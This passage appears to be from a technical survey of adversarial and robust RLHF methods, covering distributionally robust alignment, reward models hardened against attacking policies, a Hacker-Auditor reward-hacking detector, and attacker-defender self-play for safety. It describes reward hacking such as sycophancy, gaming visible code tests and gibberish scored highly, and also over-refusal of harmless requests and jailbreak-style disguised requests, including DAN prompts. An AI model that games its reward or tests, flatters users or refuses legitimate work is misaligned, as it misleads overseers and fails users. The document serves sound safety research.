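Sahu and Wells (2026) remove that penalty in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, proving the square-root rate for KL and Wasserstein opponents, again for log-linear policies. They also point out a gap in the earlier proof, which applies a bound for a fixed model to a model chosen with the same data.

Their method builds on REBEL, an algorithm that samples two answers y₁ and y₂ from the current model π_t and minimizes

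((1/η) · [log(π(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x))] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])²

The new model π should favour y₁ over y₂ more than before, in proportion to how much better y₁ scores. The opponent then gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors. Under chi-square divergence, it gives no weight to examples with errors below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their errors exceed it. Each round uses fresh answers, so the data stay current as the model's answers change.

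Sahu and Wells trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 prompts and tested them on HH-RLHF, a dataset of answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a win when training had raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For the larger model, DPO won 72.9% of the time, the KL version of DPO 75.4%, plain REBEL 75.0% and chi-square REBEL 78.0%. They did not evaluate answers that the models wrote themselves, and the results don't separate helpfulness from harmlessness.

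The Wasserstein penalty was noisy and unstable when each processor averaged it over only a few examples, so Sahu and Wells dropped the square root and penalized the squared gradient of each example. They justify this with the inequality √x ≤ x, which holds only when x is at least 1.

### Reweighting parts of an answer

In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, from April 2026, the opponent reweights spans within each answer, giving more weight to those with a high PPO loss. The method cuts each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, at points where the model gave its chosen token a probability below 5%. Such points often mark a new step in the reasoning. The method builds on reinforced token optimization (RTO), a version of PPO that uses a DPO-trained model to reward individual tokens.

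The researchers trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, from one run per method.

| Test | RTO | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| The same in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

The gain is largest on the test closest to the training data and small on translation into Spanish, an obvious shift. This suggests better training more than protection against shift. The opponent was also weak, since a KL radius of 0.01 lets it move at most 7% of the weight. The robust runs differed from the RTO run in other settings too, with half the initial drift penalty and twice as many answers generated per round, so the gain can't be attributed to the opponent alone.

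When the opponent reweighted whole answers instead of spans, the chi-square and KL versions both scored 18.6% on competition mathematics, so the spans mattered for chi-square but hardly for KL. With Qwen3-8B, the KL version raised accuracy on one programming benchmark from 60.6% to 70.2%, but ordinary fine-tuning on example answers had already reached 69.4%. The paper reports no instability, and its training curves show a steadier critic than under PPO or RTO. Running time increased by about 17%.

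### Little evidence about safety

The main experiments in these four papers test helpfulness, reasoning and the ranking of ready-made answers, but not how often a trained model gives harmful answers. The token-level paper states that it offers no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

Mandal and colleagues came closest to testing safety with the part of RewardBench where the better answer is a refusal. They checked how often their Gemma policies gave the refusal a higher probability than the harmful answer. For dangerous requests, this happened 6% of the time after ordinary PPO and 3% after robust PPO with ρ = 0.1. Robust DPO with ρ = 1 raised the rate from 36% to 48% for offensive requests but lowered it from 6% to 4% for dangerous ones. These are single runs of a small model, and they give no reason to expect robustness to shifts to improve safety.

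Training could in principle use the opponent to enforce a safety limit, by requiring E_Q[c(x, y)] ≤ d for every distribution Q in the ambiguity set. The average cost would have to stay within the limit even if users sent mostly the prompts the model handles worst. None of the four papers tries this. The constraint would cover only prompts resembling those already collected, unlike an adversary that writes new ones.

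### The worst-served annotators

An opponent can also choose among groups of people, as group DRO does among groups of images. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect minorities whose preferences disappear in an average. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method learns a separate reward function r_u for each group u and then trains the language model for the group with the lowest reward:

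max over π of min over u of E[r_u(x, y)]

Suppose 80% of users give a brief answer 1 point and a detailed one 0, and the other 20% do the opposite. A model that maximizes the average reward always answers briefly, so the majority gets 1 and the minority gets 0. A max-min model, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, answers briefly half the time and gives both groups 0.5. This halves the majority's reward and lowers the average over all users from 0.8 to 0.5. Max-min also protects a group regardless of what it wants, so if the minority prefers harmful answers to refusals, the model moves towards harmful answers.

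Deciding who is worst off requires a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide. Adding 0.5 to all the minority's scores wouldn't change any predicted choice, but the max-min model would then be brief 75% of the time instead of 50%.

Group-robust preference optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in the same year, avoids this problem by comparing DPO losses, which depend only on differences between answers. (It is also abbreviated GRPO, but is unrelated to group relative policy optimization.) It needs a separate set of comparisons for each group, and the opponent puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss. But a high loss doesn't always mean the model serves a group badly. If the members of a group choose at random, their average loss is at least 0.69 whatever the model does, and the opponent may keep giving them more weight at the expense of groups the model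 could still learn to serve better.

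## Reward models trained against a policy that tries to fool them

Reweighting recorded comparisons can't produce answers that nobody has compared, and those are the answers a reward model is most likely to get wrong. A language model trained with RLHF tends to find them. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark can score gibberish above answers written by GPT-5.

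Several groups have therefore made the search for overrated answers part of training. One player, a policy, looks for low-quality answers that score highly, and the other, the reward model, learns to score them lower. The prompts stay ordinary, unlike in games where the adversary writes hostile ones, and nobody has to cap the scores in advance.

The methods follow two main designs. In the repair design, an attacker searches for bad answers that the reward model scores highly, and developers retrain the model on those answers. In the pessimistic design, the reward model lowers its score for whatever answers the policy prefers, without anyone having to show that they are bad, as far as the recorded comparisons allow.

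Suppose annotators compared only answers of 50 and 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may then give a 5,000-word answer a very high score. Adversarial training can correct this only if the attacker writes such an answer and something identifies it as bad. A pessimistic reward model gives the answer a low score because no comparison supports a high one, but it does so even if the answer is good.

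### Repairing the reward model with found examples

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to identify bad answers without human labels. Let r₁ be the reward model under attack and r₂ the second one, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker is a language model that earns

r₁(x, y) − w · r₂(x, y) if r₁(x, y) > T(x), and r₁(x, y) − C otherwise

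The threshold T(x) is the average score that r₁ gives to the starting model's answers to prompt x. The constant C is large enough that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

The weight w was between 8 and 12. With w = 10, an answer with scores of 1 and −2 earns 21, while an answer with scores of 3 and 1 earns −7. The attacker is therefore rewarded mainly for answers that r₂ scores very low and r₁ still scores above average. Giving the two reward models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

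Disagreement between reward models is a good sign of low quality only when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in a simulation that used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's answers. The researchers therefore kept only answers whose disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.

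Each of these answers becomes the rejected half of a new comparison. The preferred half is an answer from the starting model that r₁ scores above average. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

Before any repair, the attack nearly always worked. In the simulation, it succeeded on every test prompt. The next table shows its success rate in percent against three leading reward models, with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B as judges. An attack counts as successful if the reward model prefers the attacker's answer but the judge prefers the ordinary one.

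| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The weaknesses differed between models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues trained their own reward models with 8 billion weights instead of repairing these three large models. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. In later RLHF on real preference data, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit is that training goes wrong later. Accuracy on RewardBench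 barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Using many more than 1,000 attack examples made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the examples because they are too similar to one another.

### Errors that all the reward models share

The attack can't find an answer that both reward models overrate. If r₁ and r₂ each give a bad answer a score of 3, the attacker's reward is 3 − 30 = −27, so training steers it toward other answers. Research on ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, suggests that such shared errors are common.

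An ensemble can also play the pessimistic game in a simple form. The opponent picks the lowest score for each answer from a short list of reward models:

max over π of E[min over i of rᵢ(x, y)]

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models and simulated annotators who gave the wrong label a quarter of the time. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models, reduced overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls. When the language model was trained with PPO, preventing overoptimization completely also required a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A weight of 0.01 on that penalty was enough with the ensemble, whereas a single reward model required 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

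The results were less favourable with human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant against five reward models at once. About 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, but around 50% of the assistant's answers did after training. A model trained to summarize posts wrote summaries twice as long as before. The ensemble didn't prevent either change, because its reward models all gave high scores to the same features.

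Ensembles did help when their members differed more. In one comparison, a model generated several summaries and returned the one with the highest score. That summary beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the scoring, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that even good ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, which is where reinforcement learning takes the policy. They conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

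### How a supervised loss can replace the opponent

A pessimistic opponent can choose from every reward function that fits the data reasonably well, instead of from a list of five. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, write the game as

max over π of min over r of w(E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref)) + Loss(r)

Loss(r) measures how badly r predicts the annotators' choices, and KL(π, π_ref) measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. E_b[r] is the average score of a set of baseline answers, such as those the annotators preferred. It sets the zero point for scores, which comparisons alone don't determine. The weight w sets how much the opponent gains by lowering the policy's score, and Loss(r) penalizes the opponent for ignoring the data.

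Under the assumptions below, the order of moves doesn't matter, so the policy can reply to a known r. Because of the drift penalty, its best reply has the explicit form used earlier, with probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Solving that formula for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. When this expression replaces r in the game, Loss(r) becomes the DPO loss, the terms with Z(x) cancel, and what remains is

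min over π of DPO loss − wβ · E_b[log π(y|x)]

The last term is the ordinary supervised loss, which trains the model to give the baseline answers a high probability. Training therefore needs no second player. An engineer who adds a little supervised fine-tuning to DPO is implicitly training against a pessimistic reward model.

A small example from the paper shows why the supervised term helps. There are three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only recorded comparison prefers *a* to *b*. The DPO loss is lowest when *b* has a probability of zero, no matter how the rest is divided between *a* and *c*. A policy trained with DPO may therefore give *c*, the worst answer, half the time. The supervised term rewards a high probability for *a*, so the best policy always gives *a*.

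The theorem requires that the set of reward functions considered includes the true reward and that every function in the set is bounded. The set must also be compact and behave like a convex one, which holds for linear rewards but not in general for neural networks of a fixed size. The comparisons must cover the answers of the policy used as the standard. Under these conditions, the trained policy's shortfall from that standard shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

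The theorem's guarantee depends on coverage, so it does not extend to matching a policy whose good answers are unlike any in the data. The bound is also loose because it contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is already about 22,000 for R = 5.

In the experiments, the combined loss kept the preferred answers more probable than DPO alone did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting models won 56% and 54% of comparisons against DPO models on two datasets. With 150 prompts per dataset, the standard error is about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. Both models also scored slightly higher on two public chat benchmarks.

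### Pessimism without a drift penalty

The derivation depends on the drift penalty, which holds the policy back even where a large change would be an improvement. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, remove it. Their method, PET, plays the game

min over r of max over π of w(E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) + Loss(r)

where E_ref[r] is the average score of a reference model's answers. Without the penalty, the policy's best reply no longer has an explicit form, and training a new language model after each change in r would be slow and unstable.

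PET avoids this with rejection sampling. A fixed language model writes n answers, and the policy returns the one that the reward model r scores highest. No policy that chooses from the same n answers by a different reward function can score higher under r. The policy's best response to r is therefore available without training, so PET trains only the reward model. At each step, PET samples 64 answers per prompt and trains the reward model to lower the top answer's score relative to a reference answer while still predicting human choices accurately.

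The researchers then trained a language model with PPO on the finished reward model, with and without a drift penalty. The task was to summarize online posts, and all the networks had about 1 billion weights. The win rate is the percentage of summaries that another language model preferred to ones written by a person.

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | Drift with penalty | Win rate without penalty | Drift without penalty |
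|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

On this task, a pessimistic reward model doesn't need a drift penalty, whereas an ordinary one does. But the best win rate is almost the same as that of ordinary RLHF with a penalty. The advantage was clearer on a task where the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and the true reward was known. PET reached 98.3% positive reviews there, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a drift penalty and 95.0% for DPO.

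The theory doesn't explain why training succeeded without a penalty. Its assumptions are similar to those of Liu and colleagues, but without the drift term, and it covers only policies that choose from n samples. By a standard formula, choosing the best of 64 answers can move a policy at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, from the model that generated them. PPO drifted to 114, so it could find answers far outside the range the reward model was trained on. It found no disastrous ones on this task, but a larger model or a longer run might.

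### A detector beside the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a detector to work with it. They call the two players the Hacker and the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and outputs a number A between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker is a language model that earns

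r(x, y) + a · log A(x, y)

minus a drift penalty, where a is a fixed weight. It gains from a high score but loses if the Auditor is suspicious.

Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is bad, so the Auditor needs a rule for choosing negative examples. For each prompt, the rule compares the Hacker's answer with the answers annotators preferred and rejected. It selects the Hacker's answer if it scores above the preferred one and if, in the reward model's activations, it differs from the rejected one in a different direction than the preferred one does. The positive examples come from the preference data, after a check against task-specific measures.

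The researchers take three precautions against the oscillations seen in other two-player games. After a warm-up, they update the Auditor only while the Hacker is fooling it. They keep old exploits that the Auditor still misses and mix them into later batches. They also train the Hacker against a slowly changing average of recent Auditors. These are practical measures, and there is no proof that the game converges.

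Ordinary RLHF then follows, with the score r replaced by r · A^γ. At γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. This penalizes only positive scores, because shrinking a negative score raises it. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy means agreeing with users who are wrong, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem. The helpfulness results are for the models in the sycophancy column.

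| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Plain PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6 |
| Repair by Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 |
| Repair with the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 |

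The repair method of Bukharin and colleagues does only slightly better than an ensemble on sycophancy, as one would expect if both reward models share the bias. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helps more, and using the Auditor helps most. Even with the Auditor, code gaming is almost five times as common as it was before RLHF.

Hacking also spread between tasks. When the researchers trained the Hacker only on code gaming, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%.

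Detection transferred less well between problems. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random good answer above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length and tested on the other reached 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between code gaming and either of those problems, in either direction, gave only 0.55 to 0.62. In RLHF, an Auditor trained on code gaming still lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%, but one trained on sycophancy lowered it to 38.4%.

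A related method, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), reconstructs the reward that a trained language model seems to pursue and identifies the features that are unusually active in known cases of reward hacking. An adjustable Lagrange multiplier, λ, then limits the average contribution of these features, typically to 10% to 20% of its original value.

### New exploits after the old ones

Suppose a reward model overrates three unrelated kinds of bad answer, scoring them 5, 4 and 3, while good answers score 2. An attacker that seeks the highest score finds the first kind, then finds the second once the first is fixed. If each repair fixes only one kind, the game needs three rounds, and nobody knows that number in advance. It could take fewer rounds if a repair generalized to other kinds of bad answer.

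Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how far a repair carries over to other attacks. They studied search models as well as reward models, since both give scores to texts. Their opponent is a fixed procedure that edits an answer, and training adds the penalty

max(0, r(x, edited y) − r(x, y))²

whenever an edit raises the score. The strongest version combined several kinds of edit with small changes to the numbers that represent words inside the model.

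To test a reward model, the researchers edited rejected answers for up to 512 steps and counted a success if the edited answer outscored the preferred one. For the last row, they instead inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and counted any rise in its score as a success. The figures are success rates in percent for a reward model with 3 billion weights.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
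|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word changes | 93.3 | 62.7 |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3 | 64.7 |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3 | 97.0 |
| An unrelated sentence | 2.3 | 0.03 |

Robustness to one attack is weak evidence of robustness to another. The plausible word swaps, which were not part of the training, still worked almost every time, although they took an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Training on gradient-guided swaps alone lowered that attack's success rate to 68.3%, but the plausible swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

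The combined training had a modest effect on RLHF. A language model judge preferred the resulting chat models in about 46% of comparisons and models trained on an ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%. The chat models also drifted less from their starting point. These results are consistent with less reward hacking but don't measure it directly.

None of these studies shows that the game produces a reward model that can't be fooled. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack had stopped working. The attack works only when two reward models disagree about an answer, so its failure doesn't rule out bad answers that both rate highly. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor before RLHF begins because, they argue, it has already faced a stronger opponent. They criticize retrained reward models as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but the same objection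 applies to a frozen Auditor.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that a policy and its evaluator may settle into an equilibrium with a new, better hidden form of hacking. This would look like success during training, because the attacker would no longer find answers that the evaluator recognizes as bad.

### Who decides that an answer is bad

The game needs a check from outside the reward model, and here that is usually another model. Bukharin and colleagues rely on a second reward model during training, and Beigi and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which programs had gamed their tests. When Bukharin's group tested attacks on the 70-billion-weight reward model, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of them while people confirmed 83%, so a language model judge can evidently share the weaknesses it is supposed to expose.

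This training has a firmer basis in mathematics, where the validity of a reasoning step can be checked. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one network is trained to turn a correct step into a wrong one that looks right, and the reward model is trained to catch it. The payoffs depend on whether the altered step is actually valid. No comparable check exists for questions such as whether advice is helpful, so developers would have to keep asking people.

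A judge can also be too strict. PET's win rate was lower with both a pessimistic reward model and a drift penalty (36.0%) than with either alone, so the combination suppressed some good summaries. The Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of good answers, and good answers kept about 80% of their scores on average after its adjustment. Among good answers in the sycophancy test, the correlation between rankings before and after the adjustment was only 0.58, so the adjustment often changed which of two good answers scored higher. Raising γ beyond 2 or 3 reduced hacking further but began to suppress useful behaviour.

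The error rate may be higher for unusual answers. Beigi and colleagues took the good answers in that test from the preference data, so those answers resembled what annotators had already approved. An answer that improves on the annotators' favourite in a way no recorded comparison captures would score above it and differ from it in a new direction. The rule that selects the Auditor's negative examples would therefore classify that answer as a likely exploit.

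## Attacker and defender language models trained together

A second language model can take over the red-teaming that researchers did between rounds of Safe RLHF. The attacker ρ writes a prompt x to draw out a harmful answer, the defender π writes an answer y, and a judge, usually another language model, gives the exchange a score r. In its simplest form, the game is

max over π of min over ρ of E[r(x, y)]

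The judge stays fixed, unlike the reward models that learned to resist overrated answers.

Researchers train the attacker and defender together because a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks, and because an attacker trained against a fixed defender tends to find one attack that works and repeat it.

A defender could make itself safe by refusing everything. The attacker therefore also receives harmless requests, which it rewrites to look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing them.

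### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a single language model play both attacker and defender. Their system, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025. Each game starts from a plain request, which is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the request, earning extra points for preserving its intent, and the defender answers the rewritten version. The WildGuard classifier then labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

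The defender gains or loses points for harm and for refusal, and the attacker receives the opposite amount. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use the same two terms with values of 1 and 0.5, which gives these scores:

| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +0.5 | −0.5 |
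| Harmless | Harmless and not a refusal | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that always refuses averages 1 point, while one that refuses only harmful requests averages 1.5.

Training is online, so each batch of games comes from the current model. One update adjusts the shared weights using both players' rewards. Liu and colleagues standardize the advantages separately for each role, which they found critical when one network learns from opposite rewards.

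Both players write out their reasoning before they move, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees it. This lets the attacker plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan. The hidden reasoning also reduced needless refusals on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 52.8% of harmless requests written to look suspicious without it and 85.2% with it. On Qwen2.5-14B, it made almost no difference (94.8% against 95.5%).

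### The guarantee and its premises

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender is safe against every prompt. Besides the equilibrium itself, the proof has three premises:

- The game is zero-sum.
- The judge gives an unsafe answer −1 and a safe answer at least 0.
- The defender can refuse any prompt, and the judge counts a refusal as safe.

In equilibrium, there is no prompt that the defender always answers unsafely. If there were, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's score to −1, so the defender's equilibrium score would already be that low. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

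If the defender's answers to a prompt vary, this argument limits only their average score, as Wen and colleagues point out. A defender that answers a prompt harmfully a third of the time and scores +1 otherwise averages 0.33, which the theorem allows. The high-scoring answers offset the harmful ones, and the same kind of compensation weakens Safe RLHF.

Wen and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give then has the highest score available for that prompt. Since a refusal scores at least 0, every such answer does too, and is therefore safe. The proof does not depend on the attacker. It assumes that the defender already responds as well as possible to every prompt, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

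Training may not reach either equilibrium. Gradient steps can circle a solution without converging, as happened with the walking robot, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Self-RedTeam's players also share weights, so an update meant for one changes the other, whereas the definition of an equilibrium assumes that each player can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed.

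The extra rewards for format and for preserving intent are not zero-sum either. Liu and colleagues treat them as approximate constraints on the players and argue that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses every request, and one of the constraints forbids refusing harmless ones. A defender that refuses only harmful requests might work instead, but the proof would have to be revised.

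Even at an exact equilibrium, "safe" means only that the judge gives the answer a score of at least 0. If the judge scores a type of harmful answer as safe, the theorem does not rule out answers of that type.

### Self-play against fixed prompts

To measure what the attacker adds, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed prompts. The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer. WildJailbreak is a large collection of plain and disguised requests, and its plain requests were also the starting points for training.

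| Model | WildJailbreak, before | Fixed prompts | Self-play | HarmBench, before | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 65.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 |

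Self-play did better than fixed prompts on WildJailbreak for every model. On HarmBench, the difference was at most four points, and fixed prompts did slightly better for two of the five models. The fixed prompts appear to have been plain requests, because the training set contained no disguised ones, and self-play added 50% more training examples. Some of self-play's advantage may therefore come from practice with disguised requests, whether or not the attacker adapts.

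Both versions in the table include supervised training on the model's own earlier answers to harmless prompts. Without this training, self-play cut Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding it raised the win rate to 38.1% but also raised the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

The final 14B model followed exact instructions, such as length limits, less reliably than before training (74.3%, down from 80.4%). Training on fixed prompts caused nearly the same loss, so the game isn't the cause. Scores on a broad knowledge test didn't change. The Qwen models rarely refused harmless requests, but the Llama model whose refusals had been removed answered 80.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99.2%.

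The clearest benefit of training both players is more varied attacks. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, even when the starting requests were very different. In self-play, no tactic appeared in more than 30% of prompts. The attacker trained against a fixed defender also preserved the original intent of only about 60% of requests, so it often succeeded by changing the request.

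### AdvGame and the case against zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum attacker has the wrong goal because it is rewarded for any bad answer, including a useless one. A judge might rate each answer to a harmful request twice from 0 to 10, once for compliance and once for deflection, which means steering the user towards safe information. The defender's score would be the deflection rating.

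| Answer | Deflection | Compliance | Zero-sum attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | 1 | −9 |
| Harmful instructions | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker does best when the defender produces gibberish, so it learns to write prompts that confuse the defender, which teaches the defender little about misuse. In AdvGame, the attacker instead earns the compliance score on harmful requests and the deflection score on harmless ones, and the defender earns the reverse. Compliance and deflection are close to opposites, so the game differs from a zero-sum one mainly for answers that neither comply nor deflect.

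This objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam. If its classifier labels a gibberish answer to a harmful request as harmless, the attacker gets −0.5, compared with +1.5 for a harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues did not test a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so their experiments don't show how much the change of goal matters.

They also give each player its own network because they consider a model unsafe as a defender if it can be prompted to write harmful attacks.

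The judge compares two answers side by side, because language models choose between answers more reliably than they score a single one. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts, and the judge discards any that change the request's meaning. The defender writes two answers to each remaining prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The judge then compares the two prompts using the better answer to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. The attacker and defender both learn from these choices through DPO. The prompts and answers come from a slowly changing average of each network's weights, which makes training steadier.

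In theory, AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium if the players can set the probability of every text freely. The derivation assumes that the defender receives the original request, but in practice it receives only the rewritten prompt and must infer the intent. Even at this equilibrium, the defender can give harmful answers, because the drift penalty leaves some probability, however small, on every answer the starting model might give.

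GPT-4o judged the main results, shown in the table. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful answers, and the fourth gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. DAN is a set of prompts that users wrote to get a model to ignore its rules.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
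| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| ArenaHard (chat quality) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame is much safer than Self-RedTeam on Qwen and keeps or improves chat quality on both models. But on Llama, it fails to answer 30% of the harmless requests and does worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN. Paulus and colleagues blame the refusals on the Llama attacker, which was too weak to write convincing harmless decoys. They trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves, and it answered far fewer harmless requests than the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report, so the Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam.

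Training the attacker accounts for only part of AdvGame's success. On WildJailbreak, 8.5% of Qwen's answers were harmful with the full method. Holding the attacker at a basic level raised this to 16.6%, scoring answers one at a time raised it to 30.8%, and removing the slowly changing averages raised it to 49.5%. Scoring answers one at a time also produced higher rewards during training, which suggests that the players were exploiting the judge.

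A version trained with GRPO had large swings in reward and reached 22.3%. On Llama, the GRPO version was harmful only 1.5% of the time but answered 45.6% of harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues don't conclude that GRPO is unsuitable in general, since better settings might help.

### MAGIC takes turns

MAGIC also uses two networks but returns to a zero-sum safety reward, with a small extra reward for the attacker's format. Wen and colleagues train one network at a time, starting with the defender and switching every 15 steps. Before the game, they train the attacker on thousands of example rewrites in 20 styles, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without this preparation, an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks.

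Only the attacker reasons before it moves. Wen and colleagues found that requiring the defender to reason first as well made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more harmless requests, whereas in Self-RedTeam it made Llama refuse fewer.

On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers fell from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN. The model still answered 96.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99.2%, and its general abilities barely changed. The 14B version's performance dropped more, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling from 38.1% to 31.0%.

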